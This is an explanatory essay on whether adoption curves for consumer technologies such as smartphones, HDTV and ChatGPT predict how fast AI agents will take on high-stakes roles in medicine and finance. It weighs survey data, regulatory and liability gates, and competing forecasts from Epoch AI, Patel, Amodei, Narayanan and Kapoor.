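# Do smartphone and HDTV adoption curves predict how fast AI agents will enter high-stakes roles?

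## Adoption curves, and what counts as a high-stakes role

An adoption curve plots the share of possible users who have taken up a technology over time. Economists and sociologists have drawn such curves for hybrid seed, washing machines, video recorders and the internet, and forecasters now draw them for artificial intelligence. One common forecast is that AI agents will spread at a pace similar to that at which households took up smartphones, high-definition television and ChatGPT. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task and acts on the world without a person approving each step. The forecast may be sound for agents that book holidays, but it is much less clear that it applies to agents that diagnose patients, fly aircraft or approve loans, because someone besides the user usually has to agree to their use.

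A person can install a chatbot alone in about a minute, often for free, and delete it the same evening. Adopting diagnostic software in a clinic involves more steps. LumineticsCore (formerly IDx-DR) diagnoses diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, with no doctor checking the result. It passed its pivotal trial, which ended in 2017, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it in 2018. The American Diabetes Association supported this kind of software in its 2020 standards of care, according to *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare*. National payment came in 2021, four years after the trial ended, according to *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial*. The manufacturer also took on liability by contract, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls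 exceptional.

### The logistic curve

Most adoption curves look like a stretched letter S, with a slow start, a steep middle and a flat top. The usual formula for that shape is the logistic:

share = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t0)))

Here t is the date and e is the constant 2.718. The other three numbers fix the curve.

K is the ceiling, the share of possible users at which the curve levels off, and it can be below 100%. Hall (2004), in *Innovation and Diffusion*, gives the example of electric motors, whose share of the horsepower in US manufacturing was about 4% in 1898 and levelled off at around 90%, presumably because other motors suited some specialised jobs better.

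The midpoint, t0, is the date at which adoption reaches half of K. Changing it shifts the whole curve earlier or later without changing its shape.

The parameter r sets the speed of adoption. While adoption is still small, the share multiplies by roughly e^r every year, so an r of 0.55 means growth of about 73% a year. That curve is steepest at its midpoint, where it adds about 14% of its ceiling in a year.

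Because r is hard to interpret on its own, researchers often report the takeover time, which is the number of years a technology needs to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling, K. The share reaches 10% of K when e^(−r(t − t0)) = 9, which happens ln 9 / r years before the midpoint (ln is the natural logarithm). The curve is symmetric, so the share reaches 90% of K the same number of years after the midpoint. The takeover time is therefore 2 ln 9 / r, or about 4.39 / r, so r is about 4.39 / takeover time. A takeover time of 8 years gives an r of about 0.55, and one of 30 years gives about 0.15.

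Takeover time leaves out the slow start of adoption. On a curve with an 8-year takeover, the climb from 1% to 10% of the ceiling takes more than four additional years. Takeover time is also easy to confuse with measures that cover other parts of the curve. Hall reports that the clothes washer took over 40 years to go from a quarter of US households to three quarters, while the video cassette recorder took less than 10. If the ceiling is 100%, a logistic curve covers that middle stretch in exactly half its takeover time, so Hall's figure for the recorder would correspond to a takeover time of less than 20 years.

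Two mechanisms can each produce an S-shaped adoption curve. One is imitation, in which each new buyer makes others more likely to buy, until few are left to persuade. The sociologist Everett Rogers stressed imitation in the book *Diffusion of Innovations*, and Bass (1969), in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*, built it into a sales model and tested the model on eleven products. The other is that costs and benefits differ between users. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, showed that American farmers with the most to gain adopted quickly, and the rest later or never. *Innovation diffusion in heterogeneous populations* describes the S-shape as common but not universal.

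The hybrid corn study shows that an adoption curve depends on much more than the technology itself. Griliches fitted logistic curves to 132 crop reporting districts in 31 states over the years 1933 to 1956, and Stokey (2020), in *Technology Diffusion*, describes the fits as very good. But the curves differed considerably between districts. Adoption reached 10% in parts of Iowa and Illinois in 1935 and in parts of Alabama only in 1949. Much of that delay occurred because breeders had to develop a separate hybrid for each locality. Once the seed was on sale, how quickly and how widely farmers adopted it depended largely on how profitable it was there.

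Stokey notes that Griliches set the ceilings by hand. That is reasonable when the data run long enough to show where adoption levels off, but it is much harder early on. For example, two curves could share an r of 0.55, one with a ceiling of 100% and its midpoint in year 10, the other with a ceiling of 20% and its midpoint in year 7. In year 3 they would be at 2.1% and 2.0%, a gap that an ordinary survey would miss, but in year 10 they would be at 50% and 17%. Early growth can therefore give a decent estimate of r while leaving the ceiling almost completely uncertain.

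### Invention, product, adoption, diffusion

"AI as Normal Technology", an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, separates four stages that discussions of AI progress often conflate. Invention is the development of a new method, such as the large language model. Turning that method into a product people can use is what economists usually call innovation. Adoption is one person's or organisation's decision to start using a technology, and diffusion is the technology's spread through a population of possible users. An adoption curve describes only diffusion, so a laboratory can release a much better model without changing the curve for hospitals.

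Hall also argues that people rarely abandon a technology they have adopted. A household that has bought a washing machine has already spent the money, so it keeps the machine even if it disappoints. Hall allows an exception for practices, such as management fashions, that mostly take time and effort and have benefits that are hard to verify. Using a chatbot at work looks more like one of these practices than like buying a washing machine. It is easy to start and stop, so the number of people who have tried a chatbot is weaker evidence of lasting use than the number of washing machines sold.

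This is why first use should be kept separate from intensity of use, meaning how much of the relevant work people do with the technology. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming measure both for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) in a survey of US adults aged 18 to 64. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) gives the survey's adoption figures, and the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives its working-time figures. The figures for spring 2026 are as follows.

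| Measure | Share | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adults who use generative AI | 62% | Equitable Growth |
| Workers who use it for their jobs | 45% | Equitable Growth |
| Employed adults who used it for work in the past week | 39.2% | FRED Blog |
| Work hours in which it assisted | 6.3% | FRED Blog |
| Work hours it saved | 2.2% | FRED Blog |

All five figures describe the same technology in the same country in the same months, yet the first is nearly thirty times the last. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, Bick, Blandin and Deming explain that people who used AI for work in the past week report how many days they used it and how long they actively used it on those days. The hours are rough because they rely on memory, but they would have to be wrong by a very large factor to close the gap. The hours figure is also rising, from 4.1% in autumn 2024. Still, a chart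 that compares the 62% with smartphone ownership uses the figure that makes AI adoption look most advanced.

### Assistive and autonomous use

Use of the same intensity can be assistive or autonomous. In assistive use, a person decides with the system's help, while in autonomous use, the system's output takes effect without a person's decision. Software that highlights suspicious spots on a scan for a radiologist is used assistively, and the eye-disease software in the clinic is used autonomously.

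American medicine has a more detailed scheme. The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains the codes with which US doctors bill for their services, and the AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, revised in May 2026, sorts medical software by what its output does. Assistive software supplies relevant data, and a physician or other qualified professional has to interpret it. Augmentative software goes a step further and computes something new and clinically meaningful, such as a risk score, but draws no conclusion. Autonomous software interprets the data by itself, at one of three levels:

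- At Level I it recommends a diagnosis or treatment, and a professional accepts or rejects the recommendation.
- At Level II the recommended action will go ahead, but a professional gets a reasonable chance to stop it first.
- At Level III the software starts treatment itself and continues unless a professional steps in.

At Level I of "autonomous" AI, a doctor still makes the decision, so Level I is assistive use if the test is whether output takes effect without a doctor. AI starts to take over decisions at Level II. A count of "autonomous AI" products that includes Level I will overstate how much decision-making has moved to machines.

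*Artificial intelligence in retinal care* points out that even the eye-disease software screens patients for referral and does not give a final diagnosis. This is reassuring for patients who test positive, because a specialist examines them next. But patients who test negative go home, with a recommendation to be tested again in twelve months. No doctor looks at their retinas in the meantime, so a missed case could cause harm.

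### High-stakes roles and their gates

A high-stakes role is work in which an error can kill, injure or ruin someone and for which someone is legally accountable. A person at home who asks a chatbot about chest pain may die of a wrong answer, but the chatbot is not in a high-stakes role by this definition, because nobody has hired or licensed it to answer and nobody checks its reply first. The definition applies to the work rather than the software, so if the same model edits a doctor's letters and chooses insulin doses, only the second job is high-stakes.

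Ordinary adoption data suggest that AI use may lag in high-stakes work. Equitable Growth compared actual use with scores that predict how suitable AI is for each kind of work. Use fell well short of prediction for prescribing medical treatments, which Equitable Growth attributes to privacy rules and the consequences of errors. Medical secretaries, who handle sensitive records, use AI at a rate of 16.8%, against a predicted 61%. Some of the shortfall may come from flaws in the scores, since these are comparisons rather than experiments.

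High-stakes roles often have gates, which are decisions a regulator, payer, insurer or employer must make before AI agents can lawfully or practically be used. Five gates are common, and a role may have all of them or only one or two.

- A regulator approves the product. The FDA does this for medical devices, and the EU AI Act sets strict requirements for AI in uses that it classes as high-risk.
- Somebody agrees to pay for each use. US medicine needs a billing code first, and the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* counts 43 codes for AI services, against one in 2021. Most AI services enter the list under temporary codes for emerging technologies, and a code lets a doctor bill without obliging an insurer to pay.
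- An insurer, or another party with enough money, agrees to bear the cost of errors. *Behind the mask*, an article on AI in ophthalmology, holds that a clinician who follows a wrong recommendation from software is likely liable for malpractice, and that fear of such claims deters doctors from using it. Who ought to pay is in dispute. Provider groups want the FDA to hold developers responsible for generative AI devices, as Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reported in October. An AMA brief divides responsibility between physicians, developers and healthcare organisations, according to Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*.
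- The law reserves certain acts, such as prescribing a drug, for people who hold a professional licence. Software holds none, so either a licensed person signs or the law changes. The AMA's rule that a qualified professional must interpret assistive output is billing guidance, but it follows the same line.
- The employer permits the use. This gate exists in low-stakes work as well. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, find that AI adoption in the United States and Europe goes closely with whether firms actively encourage it.

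In the formula, a closed gate holds the share near zero whatever r would otherwise be. A gate that opens late moves t0 later, much as waiting for seed did for the Alabama farmers. A gate that opens for some uses and stays shut for others lowers K. A product that has cleared every gate could still have a large r and spread quickly, and the time approval took gives a forecaster no information about that speed.

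A forecast therefore depends heavily on its reference class, the set of past cases used to predict a new one. An agent that prescribes drugs belongs to several classes, including software, medical devices and substitutes for licensed labour, and their histories differ. Adoption times vary widely even within heavy industry. Stokey summarises Edwin Mansfield's 1961 study of twelve innovations in coal, steel, brewing and railways, in which it took between 0.9 and 15 years for half of the firms to adopt an innovation, with an average of 7.8.

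Governments can also speed up or slow adoption. A mandate, a rule requiring people or organisations to use a technology, can make its adoption curve much steeper than imitation or profit would. Hall notes that local building codes held back cheap plastic plumbing pipe for years, while US airline regulators promoted new airframes and jet engines.

The last limit is fleet turnover, the replacement of old equipment by new, which caps how fast any technology built into expensive equipment can spread. According to Hall, electric power took about 40 years to spread fully through American factories, partly because owners had to redesign the whole plant around it and tended to wait until they were building a new one. Unless an AI agent can run on existing equipment, such as a hospital's computers, it has to wait until the old scanner, vehicle or cockpit wears out or someone pays to scrap it early.

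## The case that AI agents will spread at consumer speed

Some forecasters expect AI agents to spread about as fast as consumer products, partly because most agents run on computers and phones that people and companies already own, so adoption doesn't have to wait for old equipment to wear out. Their main evidence is historical. *After the ChatGPT Moment*, published in July 2025 by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in artificial intelligence, presents it in detail.

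### The household trend lines

Epoch AI started from a graph by Nicholas Felton and Karl Hartig of the share of US households that had technologies from electricity to the internet. Electricity took about four decades to reach 70% of households, and the telephone took about six. Epoch AI calculated how long each technology took to reach 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% of households, then drew a line of best fit for each threshold. On the 70% line, the time falls from about 40 years around 1900 to about 17 years around 2000. The middle column below shows the results of extending the lines to 2022, the year ChatGPT was released.

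| Share reached | Household trend, extended to 2022 | ChatGPT, weekly use in the US |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | about 8 years | just under 2 years |
| 30% | about 10.5 years | about 2.5 years |
| 50% | about 12 years | not by late 2025 |
| 70% | about 13 years | not by late 2025 |

For ChatGPT's first two thresholds, Epoch AI combined OpenAI's reported user numbers with the American share of visits to the ChatGPT website. This gives a share of people, while the trend lines show shares of households. A household counts as an adopter if even one member uses the technology, so the mismatch probably understates ChatGPT's lead.

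ChatGPT also climbed much faster than the trend lines once it had started. It went from 10% to 30% in half a year, which gives an r of about 2.7 and a takeover time of about 1.6 years in the logistic formula with a ceiling of 100%. On the trend lines, the same climb takes two and a half years, which gives a takeover time of about 8 years.

In a poll for Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025), about 35% of registered voters had used ChatGPT in the past week. More than half had used at least one AI tool, and on the trend lines, a technology takes twelve years to get that far, so Epoch AI was right that AI spread unusually fast. But anyone who had projected the steepest part of ChatGPT's curve would have expected 70% of Americans to be using it every week by about the end of 2025, and would have been badly wrong within months.

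Epoch AI names two weaknesses in the trend lines. The first is that they include only technologies that had reached all four thresholds by 2005, when the data end, which excludes even the internet. Epoch AI thinks this selection makes little difference to its conclusions, but it could matter more for recent technologies. A technology from 1985 had to reach 70% within 20 years to be included, while one from 1900 had a century. The lines therefore omit slow recent technologies but not slow old ones, which may account for some of the fall from 40 years to 17. The second weakness is that the lines don't estimate how likely a new product is to reach 70% at all.

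The other weakness is the reference class, which consists mostly of notable consumer electronics. Epoch AI responds by comparing ChatGPT with recent apps such as Spotify and Netflix. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, and probably only Pokémon Go and Threads did so faster. This is good evidence that ChatGPT was unusual even among apps. But these apps are consumer products too, so the comparison does not show whether hospitals buy software the way households buy televisions.

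Over the twentieth century, the move from early adopters to the majority became quicker, but the time to reach 10% adoption did not become measurably shorter. The fitted line for that time slopes slightly upward, which Epoch AI attributes to the small number of data points, and it is flat when every technology in the graph is included. This matters a lot for high-stakes roles, because when a product needs approval before anyone can use it, much of the delay falls in this early period.

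### From chatbots to agents

Households mostly do not use ChatGPT as an agent. In the late 2025 poll, Epoch AI found that 58% of AI users had looked up information with AI in the past week, and 18% had used it for technical tasks. People who expect agents to spread as fast as ChatGPT therefore need to explain why, and they have several reasons.

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) attributes AI's rapid adoption to its usefulness, its ability to run on existing digital infrastructure, and the ease of typing or speaking to it without training. It contrasts this with electricity, which took more than 30 years to reach farm households after cities had it, and with the personal computer, which took 20 years from its mass-market debut in 1981 to reach most American homes. Anthropic, which published the report, sells the Claude models and gains if customers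 expect rapid adoption, but these advantages are real, and agents share them.

Software also needs less local adaptation than hybrid corn did. Anthropic (2026) estimated in January that Claude use per person would even out across US states in two to five years if the trend held. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that states were still converging but countries were not, as the top 20 countries' share of per-person use had risen from 45% to 48%.

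Workers can also start using AI without waiting for their employers. Of the people in Epoch AI's poll who had used AI in the past week, 36% had used it for work, but only about 18% said their job gave them access to a chatbot. Employers therefore have less control over whether workers adopt AI than over most workplace equipment. But workers could not get an agent past a regulator or a licensing board this way.

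Once a company has connected its systems to a model, switching to a better one takes little effort. Epoch AI studied OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models, and found that nearly all paid use of Anthropic's models moved to the newest one within two months, faster than a factory could replace its motors. If weak models are holding agents back, an improvement can reach existing customers almost at once.

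Buyers do not always choose the strongest model, though. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash remained the most used Gemini model on OpenRouter after several newer versions had come out, although its share fell below half within about a month. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that by September 2026 some companies were setting cheaper models as the default for their staff. Switching quickly is also harder in work where somebody must test each new version before using it to treat patients or handle customers' money.

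Users are also handing over more of the work. Appel and colleagues found that people delegated a complete task in 39% of Claude conversations, up from 27% about eight months earlier. Businesses that connect Claude to their own software delegate even more. Of their uses, 77% counted as automation, meaning that the user hands over a task, with or without feedback along the way. A person may still read the result and decide what to do with it, so the 77% doesn't measure autonomous use.

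### Patel and Amodei on slow uptake

The boldest argument compares an agent with a new employee. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, wrote in June 2025 that the largest American companies had not rebuilt their work around language models because the models lacked basic abilities, not because management was stodgy (Patel, 2025). In December, in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he called slow diffusion "cope for missing capabilities", meaning a comforting excuse for them (Patel, 2025). In February 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he put the claim to Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

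Patel's argument starts with the difficulty of hiring people. Employers cannot easily tell good applicants from bad ones, and new recruits need months to learn the job, yet employers still pay people more than $50 trillion in wages because people are useful. An AI system can read a company's messages and documents in minutes, its copies can share what each has learned, and an employer who has vetted one copy can hire as many more as needed. An AI as capable as a person should therefore be easier to take on than a person. Patel concludes that if companies are not taking on AI systems, those systems must be less capable than people.

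Identical copies also share their mistakes, so a hospital that vetted an agent badly would repeat the error with every patient. Part of the work of hiring a surgeon is checking the surgeon's licence and insurance, and those checks are no easier for software, which cannot hold a licence.

Patel thinks today's agents lack the ability to learn on the job. In Patel's experience, language models do a seven-out-of-ten job of picking the best clips from an interview transcript, but nobody can coach them over the following months as they would a human editor. So the argument that agents will spread quickly applies only once they can learn like an employee, which Patel expects in the next decade or two.

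Amodei agreed that current models fall short of human-level AI but denied that this was the whole explanation. His example was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which a developer can set up very easily. Start-ups adopt it many months before large companies, where it has to pass legal, security and compliance reviews, and executives have to justify the spending and plan the rollout to thousands of developers. Both kinds of company can buy the same product, so the model's ability cannot explain the gap. Patel could reply that the same model is less useful in a company with old, badly documented systems. Appel and colleagues offer some support for this. They found that complex uses depend on giving the model the right context, and some firms would have to reorganise their data to do so.

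In the interview with Patel, Amodei described two fast processes: models improve, and then they spread through the economy. He summarized this as "fast adoption, but not infinitely fast". His main evidence was Anthropic's revenue, which grew from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. He expected the gap between very powerful AI and trillions of dollars in revenue to last a year or two, and thought five years possible but unlikely. Patel accepted that diffusion might cause a slight slowdown.

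Amodei, a leading advocate of fast adoption, makes an exception for medicine, his example of a field where diffusion is slow. A drug invented by AI would still have to be manufactured and approved by regulators. Covid vaccines took a year and a half to reach everyone, and polio survives after 50 years of vaccination. Amodei called polio the most difficult case and did not expect most of the economy to resemble it.

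Patel's claim implies that business use would soon level off if AI models stopped improving tomorrow, since companies would already be getting most of what the models could offer. Amodei's account implies that use would keep rising for some time as slower companies caught up.

### How far businesses have got

Nobody has run that test, but adoption did pause once. Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* reported that 45% of American businesses on Ramp, a corporate card and payments company, paid for AI in November 2025, no more than in October. Ramp thought that a jump in the models' abilities had driven growth earlier that year and that its effect had faded. Growth then resumed, and *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that the share reached 56.8% in October 2026. Much stronger models came out in between, which fits Patel's account, though adoption might have picked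 up anyway.

Ramp's customers probably adopt technology earlier than most firms, but the US Census Bureau surveys a representative sample. The share of firms that had used AI in the previous two weeks rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 25.0% at the start of November 2026, according to Kent Applied's tabulation of the survey, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Among firms with at least 250 employees, it averaged 40.7% over the six surveys to early October, according to Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*. In October 2026 the Bureau began asking about "Super Intelligence" instead of AI, so the last two results in the series are not strictly comparable with the rest.

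The two sources report different levels of adoption but about the same speed. With a ceiling of 100%, each implies an r of about 0.5 and a takeover time of about nine years, which is close to the household trend lines and several times slower than ChatGPT's early climb. The calculation uses only one year of data, and a lower ceiling would shorten the takeover time. Epoch AI had projected from earlier Ramp data, adjusted for industry, that about 80% of businesses would pay for AI by 2028. At the past year's speed, Ramp's customers would reach 80% around the end of 2028.

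Firms' short-range expectations have also been accurate. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that in the winter of 2025–26 firms expected adoption to reach 22% within six months. Adoption stood at 21.8% in late July.

However, first-use figures include people and firms that use AI very little. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found AI in use at 69% of firms. But the executives averaged only 1.5 hours a week with it, and nine in ten reported no effect on jobs or productivity at their firms. Kharazian puts monthly AI spending per employee at $16.32 in the median firm and about $10,200 in the top 1% of firms. That top 1% supplies 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from businesses, so an AI company's revenue can grow tenfold in a year without much change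 at most firms.

Figures on agents are scarcer. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, defines agents as systems that act in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own. Among respondents from companies with at least $1 billion in revenue, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the figure stayed at 22%. Adoption within any one function is much lower. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* lists 12% for IT, 11% for knowledge management, 10% for software engineering and 3% for manufacturing.

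The clearest sign of agents moving beyond programming is in customer service. Support teams' share of the AI spending that Ramp can assign to a department rose from 0.8% in June 2026 to 13.3% in October, according to Kharazian, who thinks customer-facing chatbots may be the reason. Engineering teams still accounted for 72%. Patel's account would predict this concentration, because models are strongest at programming. But programming also usually needs no approval from a regulator or licensing board, so the concentration fits equally well with the idea that such gates matter.

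The strongest recent evidence against the fast view comes from Stevens (2026), who concludes in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* that employees still start and supervise most AI use. Stevens reasons that agents working around the clock would spread AI use more evenly over the week. But Sunday's share of businesses' weekly AI use, measured in tokens (the units of text that models process), fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card transactions. The measure is indirect, because an agent that answers customers or processes orders would also be busiest on weekdays. Still, if agents were taking over large amounts of work that could run at any hour, Sunday's share would probably not have fallen by a third.

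### What the view predicts for high-stakes roles

On the household trend lines, an agent for some medical or financial decision that went on sale at the end of 2026 would reach 10% of its possible users around 2034 and 70% around 2039, which is slower than "consumer speed" suggests. At ChatGPT's pace, it would reach 10% before the end of 2028 and 30% by the middle of 2029. Patel and Amodei would measure from a later date, when the agent can do the work as well as a professional. From then, Patel's reasoning implies almost no delay, and Amodei's implies one to five years in most of the economy and longer in the hardest medical cases.

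The view also implies that high-stakes sectors should not trail far behind the rest, and they do not when measured by the share of firms that use AI at all. According to Kent Applied, 25.3% of firms in health care and social assistance used AI in the latest Census survey, compared with 25.0% of all firms. But that figure includes clinics that use a chatbot for their newsletters, and the sector includes child care.

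Long delays after an agent had proved its ability would count heavily against the fast view, and the eye-disease software's four-year wait for national payment is already one example. Advocates can answer that this software does one narrow job, and that an agent able to do most of a doctor's work would give hospitals, insurers and regulators a much stronger reason to hurry. Earlier medical devices and aircraft automation offer some evidence on whether stronger incentives shorten approval.

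The timing of growth would also help show what is holding agents back. If their limited ability is the main obstacle, their use in high-stakes work should jump when better models come out. If institutional approval is the main obstacle, use should jump when a payer issues a billing code or a legislature changes a licensing law, and new models should make little difference in between. Alternatively, most doctors and loan officers may use AI within a few years while people still make nearly every decision. On an ordinary adoption curve, this would look like a success for the fast view, even though its forecast about agents would be wrong.

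## The case that high-stakes uses take decades

Amodei treats medicine as an exception to fast adoption, but Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider slow adoption normal for any work in which errors can have serious consequences. Their essay "AI as Normal Technology", which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, predicts that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that adoption will stay slow in "high-consequence tasks".

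Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. They wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that people should therefore not start agreeing with them because a new model disappoints, or stop because of a breakthrough.

### How costly errors slow down learning

The argument starts from the claim that developers need to deploy AI to make it dependable. A model that does well in the laboratory still fails in situations nobody thought to test, and developers find many of those situations only by putting it to work. They correct the faults and release a new version into more places, where new faults appear. In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides for a World Bank talk, Narayanan wrote that AI had finished learning from the internet and now had to learn by doing.

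The speed of this loop depends on how much use each version gets. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, needed only hours because losing a game does no harm. Safety limited how much further each version of a self-driving car could go than the last, so development took more than two decades.

Suppose a hospital wants to be 95% sure that an agent makes a fatal mistake in fewer than one case in 10,000. It would need to see about 30,000 cases without a fatal mistake, because if the true rate were exactly one in 10,000, the chance of seeing none in n cases would be (1 − 1/10,000)^n, which falls to 5% when n is about 30,000. At 20 patients a day, one clinic would need about six years to treat that many. A hundred clinics would need three weeks, but few hospitals would let an unproven agent treat patients in that many clinics at once. The hospital would also have to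 start the count again for a substantially new version.

Developers learn very little from some decisions. A bank that refuses a loan, for example, never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay points out that much of what an organisation knows is unwritten and that privacy rules restrict data sharing, so developers may have to repeat the loop in each sector or even each organisation. Patel, by contrast, expects copies of an AI to pool what they learn.

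The argument's weak point is its assumption that learning requires real stakes. A hospital can run an agent alongside its doctors for months without showing them its output, so developers can count its mistakes without anyone being harmed. All hundred clinics could start on the same day. This works well for a single diagnosis, which developers can check against the doctor's, but badly for a course of treatment, because the agent's second decision would depend on how the patient responded to its first. Learning should therefore be slowest for agents that act over many steps, which are also the agents people most want to forecast.

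### Old statistics and a sepsis alarm

Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence about current practice comes mostly from their earlier paper *Against Predictive Optimization*, which lists about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting their behaviour or outcomes, such as crime, insurance risk and child maltreatment. Most of these systems use regression, a decades-old technique that adds up a small number of weighted facts about a person. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, are rare, and none of the systems use transformers, the kind of model behind ChatGPT. They conclude that diffusion in these fields lags decades behind innovation. They consider safety a major reason, since testers cannot easily foresee how a complex model will behave in every situation.

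The main example is a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool, built by the medical records software company Epic, seemed highly accurate in internal tests. In hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, one of the model's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis. That input is an excellent predictor in old records, because a doctor who prescribes those antibiotics already suspects sepsis. But a useful alarm has to come before the doctor suspects sepsis, when there is no prescription for the model to use.

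The sepsis tool shows that a model can pass its tests and then fail badly. But hospitals adopted the tool with the flaw in it, so it doesn't show that safety slows adoption. A hidden trial run would probably have exposed the flaw without risk to patients, so better testing might have delayed adoption by months, not decades.

Another, simpler explanation for regression's survival is that complex models may predict these outcomes hardly any better. Whether someone commits another crime depends on many things that no file records, and a better algorithm cannot recover them from a dozen facts. If so, agencies lost little by keeping their old formulas. They may also prefer regression because they have to give reasons for their decisions, and a short formula makes that easier.

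To separate these explanations, one could look for uses where complex models predict much better than regression. If agencies still used regression there, safety or the law would be a more likely reason. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the reasons for the lag need more empirical work.

Narayanan and Kapoor note that predictive formulas have also proliferated. Institutions have let simple formulas influence about 50 kinds of consequential decisions, which suggests that high stakes alone do not prevent automation. Replacing simple methods with complex ones has been the slow part. This still bears on AI agents, which are among the most complex kinds of software, but it is a narrower finding than "high-stakes uses take decades".

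Share trading is another case that fits the argument poorly. Automated high-frequency trading probably contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in American share prices, and regulators then introduced new curbs, including circuit breakers that halt trading. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this as a good example of regulating a new area. But the curbs came after automated trading had begun, so a field in which errors can ruin people does not always have rules limiting automation when it arrives.

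### Factory electrification

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations change slowly in all kinds of work. Their historical example is the electrification of factories, as the economic historian Paul David described it. Nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened the first central power station, electric dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics".

A steam-powered factory typically drove all its machines from one engine through shafts and belts, so the machines had to stand where the shafts ran. An owner who replaced the engine with a large electric motor kept that arrangement and gained little. Large gains came once machines had their own motors and owners could arrange them in the order of the work, as a production line. That required new buildings and new ways of controlling the process. Workers also had more autonomy, so owners had to change how they hired and trained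 people. Firms in many industries had to experiment to find what worked.

Safety had almost nothing to do with the delay in electrifying factories. Owners mostly delayed because early electrification was unprofitable and because, as Hall found, they tended to wait until they were building a new plant. Electrification therefore supports the claim that reorganisation is slow, which would be true even in an unregulated hospital. Using AI agents can remove only the wait for new equipment.

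The history of the dynamo is mainly about productivity. Dynamos were common long before factories gained much from them. Hospitals could likewise let agents make decisions for years without treating patients any better or more cheaply, so a forecast of when agents take over decisions should not rely on when the benefits appear.

A hospital's division of labour can limit what it gains from AI, much as old drive shafts limited what factories gained from electric motors. If an agent reads a scan in seconds but the patient still waits two weeks for a doctor to sign the report, the hospital gains little. Narayanan and Kapoor say they repeatedly find AI speeding up steps that were unlikely to be the bottleneck. Changing who signs may require new law, and they warn that institutional reform is much less predictable than users' habits. They give the example of air traffic control, which still relies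 on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising it.

### Where "three to five years" comes from

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) state that healthcare AI that matches human diagnosis in research settings often needs three to five more years for regulatory approval, clinical integration and the training of doctors before it is widely deployed. They contrast this with coding assistants, which developers adopted widely within one to four years.

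Their source for the healthcare figure is a 2022 Brookings Institution article by the economists Goldfarb and Teodoridis. The article contains no estimate of three to five years. They write only that innovations can take years to get through approval. Goldfarb and Teodoridis measured demand for AI skills in American job advertisements. About one advertisement in 1,850 in health care and social assistance asked for such skills, compared with more than one in 100 in the information industry. Only 126 of 4,556 hospitals had posted an advertisement asking for them.

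Their results show that health care was behind at the time, but the Census figures suggest the gap in first use has since closed.

Goldfarb and Teodoridis also found reasons for delay that have little to do with safety. Hospitals cannot easily pool their data, and doctors often decide whether to buy software that could replace some of their own tasks. Hospitals more likely to be run by professional managers asked for AI skills in clinical jobs more often than hospitals more likely to be run by doctors. Doctors may have been protecting their jobs, or they may have understood the software's problems better. The data fit both explanations. Goldfarb and Teodoridis add that AI may have spread slowly because it was not yet useful.

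Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree about whether the lag will shrink. Their source for the view that adaptation takes years regardless of technical progress is "AI as Normal Technology." Kapoor belonged to the report's writing group and Narayanan was a senior adviser, so a forecaster who cites the report and the essay as independent support would be counting one argument twice.

A delay of three to five years is still plausible, since the eye-disease software's wait for national payment falls in that range, but it is much shorter than decades. Adding it to the 13 years that the household trend lines give for reaching 70% makes the total 16 to 18 years. That total probably counts some of the delay twice, because the three to five years already include training doctors.

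The longer estimates largely reflect an earlier starting point. The two decades for driverless cars were spent on development, and the decades of continued regression use are counted from the invention of newer methods. For an agent that already works in late 2026, some of that time has passed, but how much depends on the agent's reliability.

### Stronger agents and the authors' replies

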